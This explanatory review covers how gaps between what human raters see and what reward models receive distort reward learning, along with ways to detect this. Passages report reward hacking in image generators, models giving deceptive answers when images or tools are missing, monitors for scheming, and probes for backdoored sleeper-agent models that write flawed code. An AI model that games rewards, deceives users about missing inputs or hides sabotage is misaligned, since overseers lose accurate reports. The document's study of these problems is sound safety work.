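The learner can also lack a distinction that the rater makes. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and its reward can depend only on speed, height above the table and distance from a laptop. If its owner wants the cup kept away from their body, no weighting of those three features can express that preference.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) detects this mismatch by estimating β, which measures how closely a person's choices follow a given reward. Researchers usually fix β in advance. If a reward favours one option by 1 point in each of 10 comparisons and the person picks the favoured option 9 times, the best estimate of β is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they pick it only 5 times, the estimate is zero. When β is low for every reward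 the robot can express, the person's feedback looks random under all of them, which suggests that the robot is missing a feature.

The owner might really be choosing at random. A simple way to tell is to repeat the comparisons. Someone who chooses at random will often change their answer, whereas someone who cares about a missing feature will tend to give the same one.

For physical corrections, the method looks for wasted effort. Let u be the person's push and u* the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features in the same way. The estimate is

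β = k/(2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height, and someone pushes with a force of 5, made up of 3 downward and 4 sideways. A downward push of 3 would have changed the height just as much, so the bracket is 25 − 9 = 16. If 4.9 of the force had been downward, the bracket would be about 1 and the robot's confidence about 16 times as high.

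In a study with 12 participants, the robot either learned fully from every correction or scaled its learning by this confidence. When participants corrected something the robot had no feature for, scaling brought its final behaviour significantly closer to the target. When the robot had the feature, scaling made no significant difference. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with scaling, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task. Ignoring a correction stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

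The test can also miss a problem when features are correlated. In another experiment, 12 people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies. From one starting position, some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. The robot's confidence was low when the paths did not avoid the laptop, so varied demonstrations can help expose the missing feature.

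A person and a robot may define a feature differently even when they share a name for it. When people were asked to show a robot how to keep a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot measured closeness by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so its ideal path went straight down and then along the tabletop. Sensible demonstrations looked like poor attempts by this measure, and the robot needed several of them to identify the right feature.

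### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask a person to teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had people move the robot's arm from places where the feature was strong to places where it was absent, such as from above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. A network learned the feature from about ten of these movements, and the robot then used the original correction to work out how much weight to give the feature.

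Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught a simulated robot three features. Rewards that used their features were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from expert demonstrations of the whole task. But the researchers told participants which feature to teach. Identifying which feature the robot lacks may be harder, and someone who wants the robot to move "comfortably" may not know how to demonstrate that.

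Adding a feature after every failure makes it easier for a robot to learn from coincidences, because the set of features keeps growing. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that learned to avoid a laptop while a vase stood on top of it. When the laptop moves and the vase doesn't, the robot may fail to identify which one to avoid. It already has the right feature but has attached it to the wrong object. The paper's method checks for this error before requesting a new feature.

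In their 2023 paper, Bobu and colleagues include this concern in their measure of alignment:

alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of dimensions in φ_R).

The sum measures how badly the best linear transformation, F, of the robot's representation reproduces the person's. The last term, whose weight λ the designer chooses, penalises representations with more dimensions than they need. The formula is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe the person's representation, φ_H, directly.

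*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for a related gap in the feedback. It assumes that a feature varies little between demonstrations when people consistently control it, so wide variation may mean that they neglected it. The robot names that feature and asks for demonstrations that address it. This works for features the robot already has, but someone who wants it to avoid their body may first have to give it a new feature.

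*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) provides evidence that mismatched features cause errors in the learned reward. Each simulated robot starts with a deliberately faulty set of features and receives a correction in words, such as a request not to spill coffee on a laptop. A language model then adds missing features, broadens narrow ones (such as from laptops to all electronics) and removes irrelevant ones. On a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best possible path, robots that needed all three kinds of repair scored 0.99 with this method and 0.69 with a method that could only add features.

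Twelve people also typed corrections for a simulated arm, and rated the full method significantly higher than the add-only method at understanding their intent. The researchers had set the preferences in advance, using ones most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The method relies on the language model's common sense, which can fail when someone's preferences are personal or unusual.

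### Differences in reading text and images

A language model used as a rater may take in an answer differently from people. Many chatbots format answers in Markdown, which uses symbols such as hashes and asterisks to mark headings and bold text. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people and five language models compared 30 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair written in Markdown and the other in plain prose. The people chose the Markdown version in 57 percent of their 60 verdicts, while four of the five models chose it almost every time.

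The human raters saw the formatting rendered as headings, bullets and bold type. The paper describes this as matching what the models saw, but a model that reads text would normally receive the raw Markdown symbols. This difference might contribute to the models' bias towards Markdown, although they may simply have learned to favour it. Giving a model that can read images both the text and a screenshot of each pair would help separate these explanations.

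Spelling is another case. A person reads a word as letters, whereas a language model usually receives it as one or more tokens. Software can convert the tokens back into the exact text, but a token's number doesn't show which letters it contains, so the model has to have learned the spelling during training. A person can see at a glance that a line of an acrostic starts with the wrong letter, while a model grading the poem may miss it. This difference alone doesn't show that models' grades are wrong often enough to affect training.

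A vision encoder, which converts images into numbers for a model, might represent two photographs of a kitchen similarly because the lighting matches, even though a cup is upright in one and has spilled in the other. The formal model in *What Matters to You?* (2023) gives the person and the robot separate representations of the same images, and *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) uses people's preferences to bring the robot's representation closer to theirs. Such models allow for a mismatch, but that doesn't show how much the mismatch affects feedback.

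*WebMMU* (2025) compared human ratings of web pages generated from mock-ups with a language model's ratings of the same pages. The rank correlations were 0.39 for layout, 0.33 for spacing and 0.46 for alignment. The paper attributes these moderate correlations to the subjectivity of the task. It is hard to tell from them whether the model perceived the pages differently from the human raters or perceived them the same way and preferred different designs.

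*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) finds that model judges gave less weight than developers to clear, unambiguous code when judging edits, and too much weight to whether the code works when judging completions. Models may overemphasize whether code works because they can check it from the code block alone. If so, part of the disagreement may come from what developers know about the rest of the project.

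### Do large models already share human concepts?

Large language models learn from human writing, so they might already draw the distinctions people draw. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some support. Human experts agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on texts that different models labelled the same way, but only 60 percent of the time on texts that divided the models. Models and experts therefore seem to find many of the same cases difficult, although they could still resolve them differently.

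A model judge's agreement with people should also be compared with how well people agree with each other. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.5's agreement with the majority vote of human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.591, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Pairs of human experts averaged 0.724. The paper treats the experts' average as the human ceiling and puts the model at 82 percent of it. This probably overstates the model's performance, because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes and is usually easier to agree with than a single person.

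Adding one sentence that asked the earlier GPT-5.4 for more conservative judgements raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.48. Some of the disagreement therefore came from how strict the model was, which is easier to fix than a missing concept.

The human view isn't always better, either. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared how people and language models applied descriptive labels, and an independent expert judged the results without knowing who had produced them. Overall, the expert was equally likely to prefer the human or the model interpretation. People and models rarely agreed on when to apply the label "Inquiry and Deep Questions". In disputed cases, the expert endorsed 65 percent of the models' uses of the label and 23 percent of the people's. Using human labels like these as the reward could teach a model to apply the concept too narrowly.

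These results concern whether people and models have similar concepts, but the person in the courtyard knew what a gap was and didn't include this one in their picture of the wall. A learner with the same concepts would still infer a dislike the person didn't have if it assumed the person had noticed everything it noticed. More capable models may notice more of what people overlook, so this error could become more common unless the learner also takes people's construals into account.

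## When the reward model receives a different input from the rater

A reward model can predict raters' choices only from its own input. If raters respond to something missing from that input, training attributes their preference to whatever feature in the input tends to accompany it. The fitted reward is then wrong even if the labels are correct. This differs from the case where raters see less than the policy, which makes the labels themselves unreliable.

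### Soft lighting and correct hands

Suppose raters compare pairs of generated pictures of people. One picture in each pair has correct hands, and raters choose it 90 percent of the time. They don't care about the lighting. The reward model receives a shrunken copy in which the hands are blurred but the lighting is still visible. Hands are a realistic example because the checklist *VisionReward* (2024) uses to score images includes four questions about how correct the hands are.

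Now take the pairs in which exactly one picture has soft lighting, and suppose that in 70 percent of them it is also the one with correct hands. The softly lit picture then wins

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

of the comparisons, so the reward model gives soft lighting an advantage of ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. A model that could see the hands would give them ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and give the lighting nothing.

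With a penalty strength of 0.1, training on this reward multiplies the odds of soft lighting by about 760. Among softly lit pictures, the reward is the same for good and bad hands, so the share with correct hands doesn't change. If the policy draws hands badly in any light, they don't improve. This could easily happen if the 70 percent came from another image generator that draws better hands and tends to use soft light. If soft light also goes with correct hands in the policy's own pictures, hands improve somewhat, but only until every picture is softly lit.

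A developer could break the link between soft lighting and correct hands by choosing pairs in which the softly lit picture has correct hands half the time. Softly lit pictures would then win 50 percent of comparisons, so the reward model would not learn to reward soft lighting, but it would not learn to reward correct hands either. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a related precaution for a reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of human votes. Its developers randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. This makes it harder for the model to learn to reward those properties by mistake, but also harder for it to learn voters' real preferences for them.

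### Cut images and cut text

Image generators trained on learned rewards show this kind of behaviour. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that existing rewards miss structural flaws, and that training on HPS, a reward model fitted to human preferences, often produces oversaturated colours. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes work suggesting that reward models may score leftover noise as texture detail.

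Low resolution is one possible cause, but a reward model can also receive a clear picture of a hand and still fail to judge it. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on preferences erodes a model's visual understanding, even when the model starts out strong.

The effect of a cut-off is easier to measure in text. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, accepts at most 77 tokens. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) tested it on 22,000 pairs, each with a real caption and an altered version. The captions averaged 150 words, and in 43 percent of pairs the alteration came after the cut-off, so CLIP gave both versions the same score. Developers also use CLIP scores as rewards for image generators. If they trained a reward model with this limit on raters' choices, and raters rejected a picture because it didn't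 match the last line of a long prompt, the model could only fit that rejection using other features of the picture or the part of the prompt it received.

A reward model's accuracy can also depend on which end of a long text is cut. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) found that accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was lowest when truncation removed the end of long examples. The two replies in a comparison usually follow the same conversation, so cutting the end probably removed part of what the raters had compared.

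However, missing text doesn't always lower accuracy. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on only the opening tokens of each response and found that these models could still assess full responses effectively. The opening may often contain what raters judge, or it may just correlate with what comes later, since a response that starts carefully tends to continue carefully. If it only correlates, a policy trained on this reward could learn to write a careful opening and neglect the rest.

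### High accuracy with the wrong reward

The two inputs can also differ in kind. In the 2017 robot experiments, raters watched video, but the reward model scored simulator data such as joint angles and speeds. That data may omit something obvious in the video, and it contains many numbers that a rater never considered.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on preferences in three simulated tasks. They generated the preferences from a known reward, so they could check what the reward model had learned. They gave it 52,326 comparisons and every variable needed to work out the true reward.

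| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward scored the worse policy higher in all three tasks, so the reinforcement learning had successfully optimized the reward, and the reward itself was wrong. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly every example. The reward model therefore gave credit for moving the spoon further in that direction rather than for bringing it closer to the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon past the person's face and behind their head.

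In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. Removing these irrelevant variables greatly improved the robot's performance, which got worse almost in proportion to how many remained. Tien and colleagues also report that hiding variables that do affect the reward can make the problem worse. A reward model therefore needs the variables that raters respond to, but extra variables make errors more likely.

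### Reward models that barely use the picture

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in reward models that score answers to questions about images. They built these from InternVL2-8B, a model that accepts text and images, and trained one on each of three datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V judged the answers. POVID pairs a standard answer with a version that has errors deliberately added, and RLHF-V pairs a model's answer with a person's correction.

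The reward models picked the preferred answer 91.4 percent of the time on average when tested on new questions from the dataset each had trained on. Versions trained and tested without images scored only 1.2 points lower. On the other two datasets, the models with images averaged 68.1 percent. The one trained on POVID scored 100 percent on POVID but 47.8 percent on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing.

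The text contained clues that worked only within one dataset. The errors inserted into POVID answers often described things the question hadn't asked about, so a model could learn to reject irrelevant description without looking at the image. Length was another clue, but balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers lowered the text-only models' accuracy only slightly.

Li and colleagues tested how much the models with images relied on such clues by dividing each unfamiliar test set into pairs the text-only model got right and pairs it got wrong. The models with images were, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs it got wrong. Some of that gap may exist because certain pairs are difficult for any model. The datasets are also an imperfect guide to human feedback, because only RLHF-V used human labels.

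They also tested coarse input by changing how many sub-images the model could divide a picture into. With more sub-images, the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V generally did better on unfamiliar datasets, though going from 6 to 12 added little. Accuracy on the familiar dataset hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would see no reason to supply more detail.

Their remedy trains a text-only model alongside the main one and gives each example the weight

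L_text / (L_text + L_main),

where each L is that model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the rater's choice. Suppose the main model gives the right choice a probability of 0.8. If the text-only model gives it 0.95, the example gets a weight of about 0.19. If the text-only model gives it 0.2, the weight is about 0.88. Training thus concentrates on examples where the text is misleading. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, and accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4 to 90.2 percent.

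The improvement carried over to choosing answers. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question in MM-Vet, a test of visual skills, and a reward model picked one. The ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score from 43.4 to 39.9, whereas the reweighted one raised it to 44.5. Reweighting works because the main model has access to the image. It couldn't teach the model in the lighting example to judge hands, because no training example shows them.

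### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input. This includes facts that only the rater can see, the rater's identity, and the criterion the rater was told to apply. The paper proves that standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each option by its average chance of winning against the other options, with a comparison against itself counted as a tie.

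Write z for the hidden context and p(a, b) for the share of comparisons that a wins against b, averaged over z. Assume that the dataset has unlimited comparisons and covers all pairs equally, and that the reward model can give each option any score. At the best fit, the score û(a) satisfies

λû(a) + Σ σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over every option c, and λ sets a small penalty on large scores. The right side is the number of wins that a gets on average, which is its Borda count multiplied by the number of options. The left side is the number of wins the scores predict, plus the penalty term. It increases with û(a) in the same way for every option, so an option with more wins must have a higher score.

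A reward model that receives a different input from the raters can put two options in the wrong order even when most raters agree on which is better. Suppose an assistant suggests what to wear. Raters know the weather, but the reward model receives only the suggestion. On warm days, which make up 60 percent of the data, raters prefer a T-shirt to a jumper and a jumper to a winter coat. On cold days, they prefer the jumper to the coat and the coat to the T-shirt.

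The T-shirt beats each alternative 60 percent of the time. The jumper beats the T-shirt only 40 percent of the time but always beats the coat, so it averages 70 percent. With a negligible penalty, the jumper's score is about 0.3 higher than the T-shirt's. The reward model therefore predicts that raters will choose the jumper over the T-shirt 58 percent of the time, although they do so only 40 percent of the time. If the developer had left the coat out of the dataset, the T-shirt would have scored highest.

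The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and lose 1 point by reading about it, while the others gain 20. Including the information is worth 3.2 points on average, but it wins only 20 percent of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

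If the low-income students gained only 2 points, including the information would lose 0.4 points on average. Every user would still make the same choices, so the two cases can't be told apart from the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover the averages if raters reported their values accurately and on the same scale.

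Hidden context can also be harmless. If it adds random variation to each option independently and with the same distribution, the Borda count ranks the options in the same order as their average values, under a mild condition. The weather does not meet these conditions because it changes the value of a T-shirt far more than that of a jumper.

### Estimating a spread of values

To expose hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to estimate a distribution of values for each option. In one version, an option has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the model predicts

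P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An option whose value varies a lot wins closer to half of its comparisons, whatever it is up against. A single pair can't reveal this, because a win rate of 66 percent fits a slight but steady advantage as well as a large but variable one. The pattern emerges only from comparisons with many alternatives.

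They tested the method on options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value equals its number. From 0.8 up, its value is either twice its number or zero, with equal probability. Option 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average, but it beats each option below 0.8 only half the time, so it has the same Borda count as option 0.4. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, while the new method correctly gave the options from 0.8 up a wide spread of values.

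For a whole dataset, r² is the share of the variation in value that the visible input explains. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With the normal-distribution version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A version that spread probability over fixed values gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the hidden criterion, since r² was lowest for the combined data, but their values differ so much that r² is more useful for comparing datasets than for testing one against a fixed threshold.

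Developers can also use the spread to make a reward more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher 25.1 percent of the time. For the fixed-value version, the figure was 32.1 percent when it scored each reply by the mean of its distribution, and 13.4 percent when it used the bottom 1 percent. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. A wide spread indicates that raters' choices depend on something missing from the reward model's input, but the developer still has to find out what it is.

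### When the learner misjudges the state

Even a learner that receives everything the rater saw may draw the wrong conclusion about the state. Zolnouri and Cayci analyse how this error affects the reward it learns. In their setup, the rater makes choices based on the correct beliefs given a recorded history of observations and actions. The learner uses an imperfect model of the environment to compute its own beliefs from the same history, then fits the weight of each feature in the reward.

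Suppose two clips differ only in whether a robot hand is holding a ball, and raters value the grasp at 5 points. The correct probabilities that the hand is holding the ball are 90 percent in one clip and 10 percent in the other. The expected difference is 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, so with β = 1 raters prefer the first clip 98 percent of the time. If the learner's probabilities are 60 and 40 percent, it can fit this preference only by valuing the grasp at 20 points. Suppose it also correctly learns elsewhere that cracking the ball costs 10 points. The learned reward will then favor a grip that cracks the ball over no grip at all, although raters would prefer no grip.

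Zolnouri and Cayci prove a bound on the error in the weights that has roughly this form:

error ≤ C₁√(d/N) + C₂Tε/√ζ + C₃√ζ.

Here N is the number of comparisons, d the number of features, T the number of steps in a clip, and ζ a regularisation setting. The belief error, ε, is the average gap between the learner's beliefs and the correct ones. The gap at each step is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same event. In the example, ε is 0.3. T multiplies ε because an error in belief shifts the expected features at each step, and these shifts add up over the clip.

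Only the first term shrinks with more labels. With the chosen ζ, the sum of the other two grows roughly as the square root of the belief error ε, so halving that sum requires cutting ε to about a quarter of its value.

The belief error depends on how well the learner models the environment and on whether old mistakes fade. Zolnouri and Cayci guarantee that they do if

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the environment starts from two different states, and κ_Φ does the same for the observations that two states produce. Each lies between 0 and 1. If κ_P is 0.7 and κ_Φ is 0.5, the left side is 0.75, and the expected belief error never exceeds four times the bound on what a single step adds. But if two states can each persist indefinitely, as when a package stays installed or uninstalled, κ_P is zero and the condition always fails. Zolnouri and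 Cayci accept that it can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments. The bound on reward error still applies if the learner gets sufficiently accurate beliefs in some other way.

They tested the reward bound in simulations with 10 to 50,000 comparisons and belief errors from 0.05 to 0.30, which they introduced directly. More comparisons reduced the reward error, and larger belief errors generally increased it. The measured errors were well below the bound, which is very loose. With their settings and a belief error of 0.05, the two terms in the bound that don't shrink with more comparisons add up to about 8, but their limits on features and weights alone keep the error below about 4.4. Even with unlimited comparisons, the bound becomes informative only when the belief error falls below about 0.013.

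The theorem also doesn't cover causes that only the rater can see, because it assumes that the rater's choices follow from the history the learner receives. In the lighting example, a learner could correctly infer from the shrunken pictures that the softly lit one has a 70 percent chance of having correct hands and the other a 30 percent chance, so its belief error would be zero. But to fit the 66 percent of comparisons that soft lighting wins, it would assign correct hands a value of about 1.66 instead of 2.2, and it would still score the softly lit picture 0.66 higher.

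## How to detect the distortion

A developer can detect an observation mismatch by showing raters more information and checking whether their verdicts change, or by withholding an input from a model and checking whether its output changes. A developer can also look inside the policy for signs of an error that doesn't show in its output. A reward model's accuracy on new labels won't reveal the mismatch.

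### Judging the same outputs twice

In paired-view labelling, raters judge the same outputs under the usual view and under the fullest view available. For the software agent, the usual view might be the log, and the fullest view might add access to the machine so raters can check what the agent installed.

Suppose raters judge 1,000 outputs in both ways:

| | Full view: approve | Full view: reject | Total |
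|---|---|---|---|
| Usual view: approve | 520 | 180 | 700 |
| Usual view: reject | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

With the full view, raters withdraw 180 approvals and overturn 30 rejections. Some of these changes have nothing to do with the view, because people don't always give the same verdict twice, so the developer also asks for second verdicts under the usual view. If 30 of those verdicts flip each way, inconsistency can account for all 30 overturned rejections and 30 of the withdrawn approvals. The other 150 withdrawn approvals, 15 percent of all outputs, are overestimates probably caused by the limited view.

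The subtraction is approximate because it assumes that raters are about as consistent with the full view as with the usual one. The estimate also has sampling error, about 26 either way if the repeat labelling covers 1,000 outputs too. With only 100 outputs, the estimate would be 15 overestimates, give or take 8.

Comparing the two approval rates can miss errors that cancel out. If raters withdrew 90 approvals and overturned 90 rejections, they would approve 700 outputs under both views, but the same correction would still leave 60 overestimates and 60 underestimates. The theorem by Lang and colleagues shows that training can exploit both kinds of error.

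When raters judge the same outputs twice with the same view, they should change about as many approvals to rejections as rejections to approvals. If they change 50 approvals but only 10 rejections, they have probably become stricter, perhaps because someone told them the study was looking for mistakes. Collecting the same-view and changed-view second verdicts in a random order keeps such a shift from looking like an effect of the view.

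The developer also has to choose who gives the second verdict. The same rater may remember the first verdict and defend it, which would hide some overestimates. A different rater brings different standards. In the programming study by Wen and colleagues, different raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63. At an approval rate of 70 percent, that correlation implies that changing the rater alone would switch about 78 of every 1,000 verdicts from approval to rejection, and about 78 from rejection to approval.

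Both verdicts must also be answers to the same question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test of how well a monitor (a second model that looks for misbehaviour) could detect scheming from a model's written reasoning. The monitor seemed to do worse than it had with an earlier model. Staff reviewed the errors and found that the monitor often flagged anything broadly suspicious, while the grader that supplied the correct answers counted only one specific failure. Much of the apparent decline may therefore have come from different instructions, and OpenAI withdrew the test until it could fix this.

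When two verdicts differ, the one based on more information may be the mistaken one. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model with web access looked for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers, and people independently checked the same claims. The model and the people agreed 75 percent of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the model tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did. Without inspecting the disagreements, a developer can't tell overestimates from mistakes made with the full view.

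Models are convenient raters for this kind of comparison because they can judge a case afresh each time. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a monitor received either an agent's reasoning alone, its actions and final outputs alone, or everything it had generated. The monitor was much more informative with the reasoning or the full record than with only the actions and outputs. In later sabotage tests on GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI found that monitors that saw the actions did significantly better than monitors that saw only the reasoning. A developer may therefore need to test each part of the view separately to learn which omissions matter.

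### Measuring again as training proceeds

In the example, 550 outputs pass under the full view for every 700 that raters approve under the usual one. If raters approve 800 outputs under the usual view after another week of training, about 629 of the new outputs should pass under the full view at the old ratio. If a new paired sample shows that the number is still 550, the extra training has only made outputs look better under the usual view.

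A false positive rate measured before RLHF is unreliable afterwards, because training favours outputs whose errors raters miss in their usual view. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a developer who relied on the earlier rate would have underestimated the number of wrong programs that raters approved after RLHF by more than a third.

Each new sample should come from the current policy. A developer can also anticipate the effects of a little more training by generating several outputs per prompt and having raters judge the highest-reward ones, since training makes such outputs more common. If the raters' limited view explains overestimates in 15 percent of ordinary outputs but 35 percent of the highest-reward ones, the problem will probably grow.

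Paired-view labelling works best when raters see less than the model or run out of time. It won't detect a reward model that receives the wrong input, because the raters' labels may be correct under both views. To detect that, the developer has to compare the reward model's scores with the full-view labels. Paired-view labelling also works poorly when a rater overlooks something visible. Someone who missed the gap in the courtyard wall may miss it again, so the second view has to point it out.

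When raters know more than the model, the developer can check how ratings change when raters see only what the model received. If raters reject an answer when they have the reference answer but find it reasonable when they don't, the model may have had no way to get it right.

### Taking the image away

If a model's answer depends on an image, removing the image should change the answer. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often the models' responses were deceptive. The rate was 87 percent for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 9 percent for GPT-5's reasoning version. In a similar test with broken browsing tools, the rates were 61 and 11 percent.

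OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on cases like these by disabling tools or removing important content from users' requests, then rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The low rates suggest that this training works for the kinds of missing input it covers, but they are weaker evidence about kinds that nobody thought to include.

The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports these deception rates:

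| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with strict rules, such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to mention that the image is missing. But the rate also rose by about 20 points under lenient rules, so strict rules can't explain the whole increase. The 9 percent for GPT-5 may not be comparable with these figures, because it is the share of responses classified as deceptive, while the later card describes measuring whether the model attempted an answer.

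Deception in ordinary traffic fell over the same period. Requests with missing images are presumably rare there, so the overall rate could fall while this failure became much more common. A developer who tracked only ordinary traffic would probably have missed it.

OpenAI estimated deception in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by having each new model rewrite the last reply in a broad sample of ordinary conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again withheld something, this time a working search tool, but the card's tests for deceiving users don't include a missing image. In an updated version of the search test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem nearly 16 times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Sol. The older version of Luna, another model in the family, failed to acknowledge it nearly 3 times as often as the newer one.

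Anthropic runs a similar test. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the test uses 500 prompts with missing context, such as absent attachments, and 500 that require tools the model doesn't have.

Models that serve as raters should be tested this way too. The Decoder describes a study by Asadi, O'Sullivan, Cao and colleagues in which four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, reached 70 to 80 percent of their usual scores on six visual benchmarks without receiving any images. Lucky guesses account for some of this. On questions with four options, a model that normally gets 80 percent right would get about 25 percent right by guessing at random, which is 31 percent of its usual score. The rest could come from general knowledge or from clues in the wording.

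When asked about medical images that didn't exist, Gemini 3 Pro often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but most of its answers named a specific disease. If a model like this graded medical answers and an image failed to load, its labels might show no sign that anything was wrong.

### Withholding the passage from a reward model

A reward model can't admit that something is missing, so the developer has to look for changes in its score. Write r(q, s, a) for the score of answer a to question q about story s. The developer replaces the story with another of similar length, s′, and calculates

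Δ = r(q, s, a) − r(q, s′, a).

Replacing the story is safer than deleting it. A reward model that has never received a blank passage might change its score just because the input is unusual.

If Δ is exactly zero in every case, the story probably never reaches the reward model. This check would have shown that neither reward model received the passage in the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues. A developer can also locate a cut-off by changing one sentence at a time, moving further into the text. Changes beyond the cut-off do not affect the score.

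When Δ isn't zero, the story affects the score, but the reward model may still be using the story badly. Invented quotations provide a stricter test. A reward model that checks quotations should give an argument with a genuine quotation a higher score alongside its own story than alongside another, say 3 and 1, and give an argument with an invented quotation a 1 alongside both. If both arguments instead score 3 alongside their own story and 2 alongside another, the reward model may only be checking whether the topic matches.

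Removing an input that the reward model normally uses may not change the score if another input contains the same information. For example, an agent's summary may repeat the error message from its log. To check for this, the developer can remove both the log and the summary, or edit one so that they conflict.

A developer could run the same test on human raters by hiding the passage from some of them and comparing how often each group approves wrong answers. If the rates are equal, the raters who had the passage got little use out of it in the time allowed.

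Changing a detail of the input for some raters can also help detect whether raters see the input differently from the model. Suppose one group judges the courtyard detour with the gap in the wall, and another judges it after the developer has filled the gap in. If both groups find the detour equally sensible, the first group may not have noticed the gap or may not have cared about it. Asking them whether there was a gap would help distinguish these explanations.

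Removing an input can show that a reward model ignores something it should use, as with the reward models that scored answers about pictures almost as accurately without the pictures. But developers can only remove an input that they have thought of and have available. In the robot hand example, withholding parts of the video could not have revealed that the missing information was depth.

### Reading the model's activations

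As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the model or its output, such as whether a program it has written contains a deliberate flaw. If the model's activations represent an error that the rater can't see, a probe might detect the error without anyone having to find it in the output.

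MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had used a very simple probe on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. These ones wrote flawed programs. The researchers built the probe from two short texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no":

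v = h(no) − h(yes).

To score a new output, the probe measures how far its activations point in the direction v.

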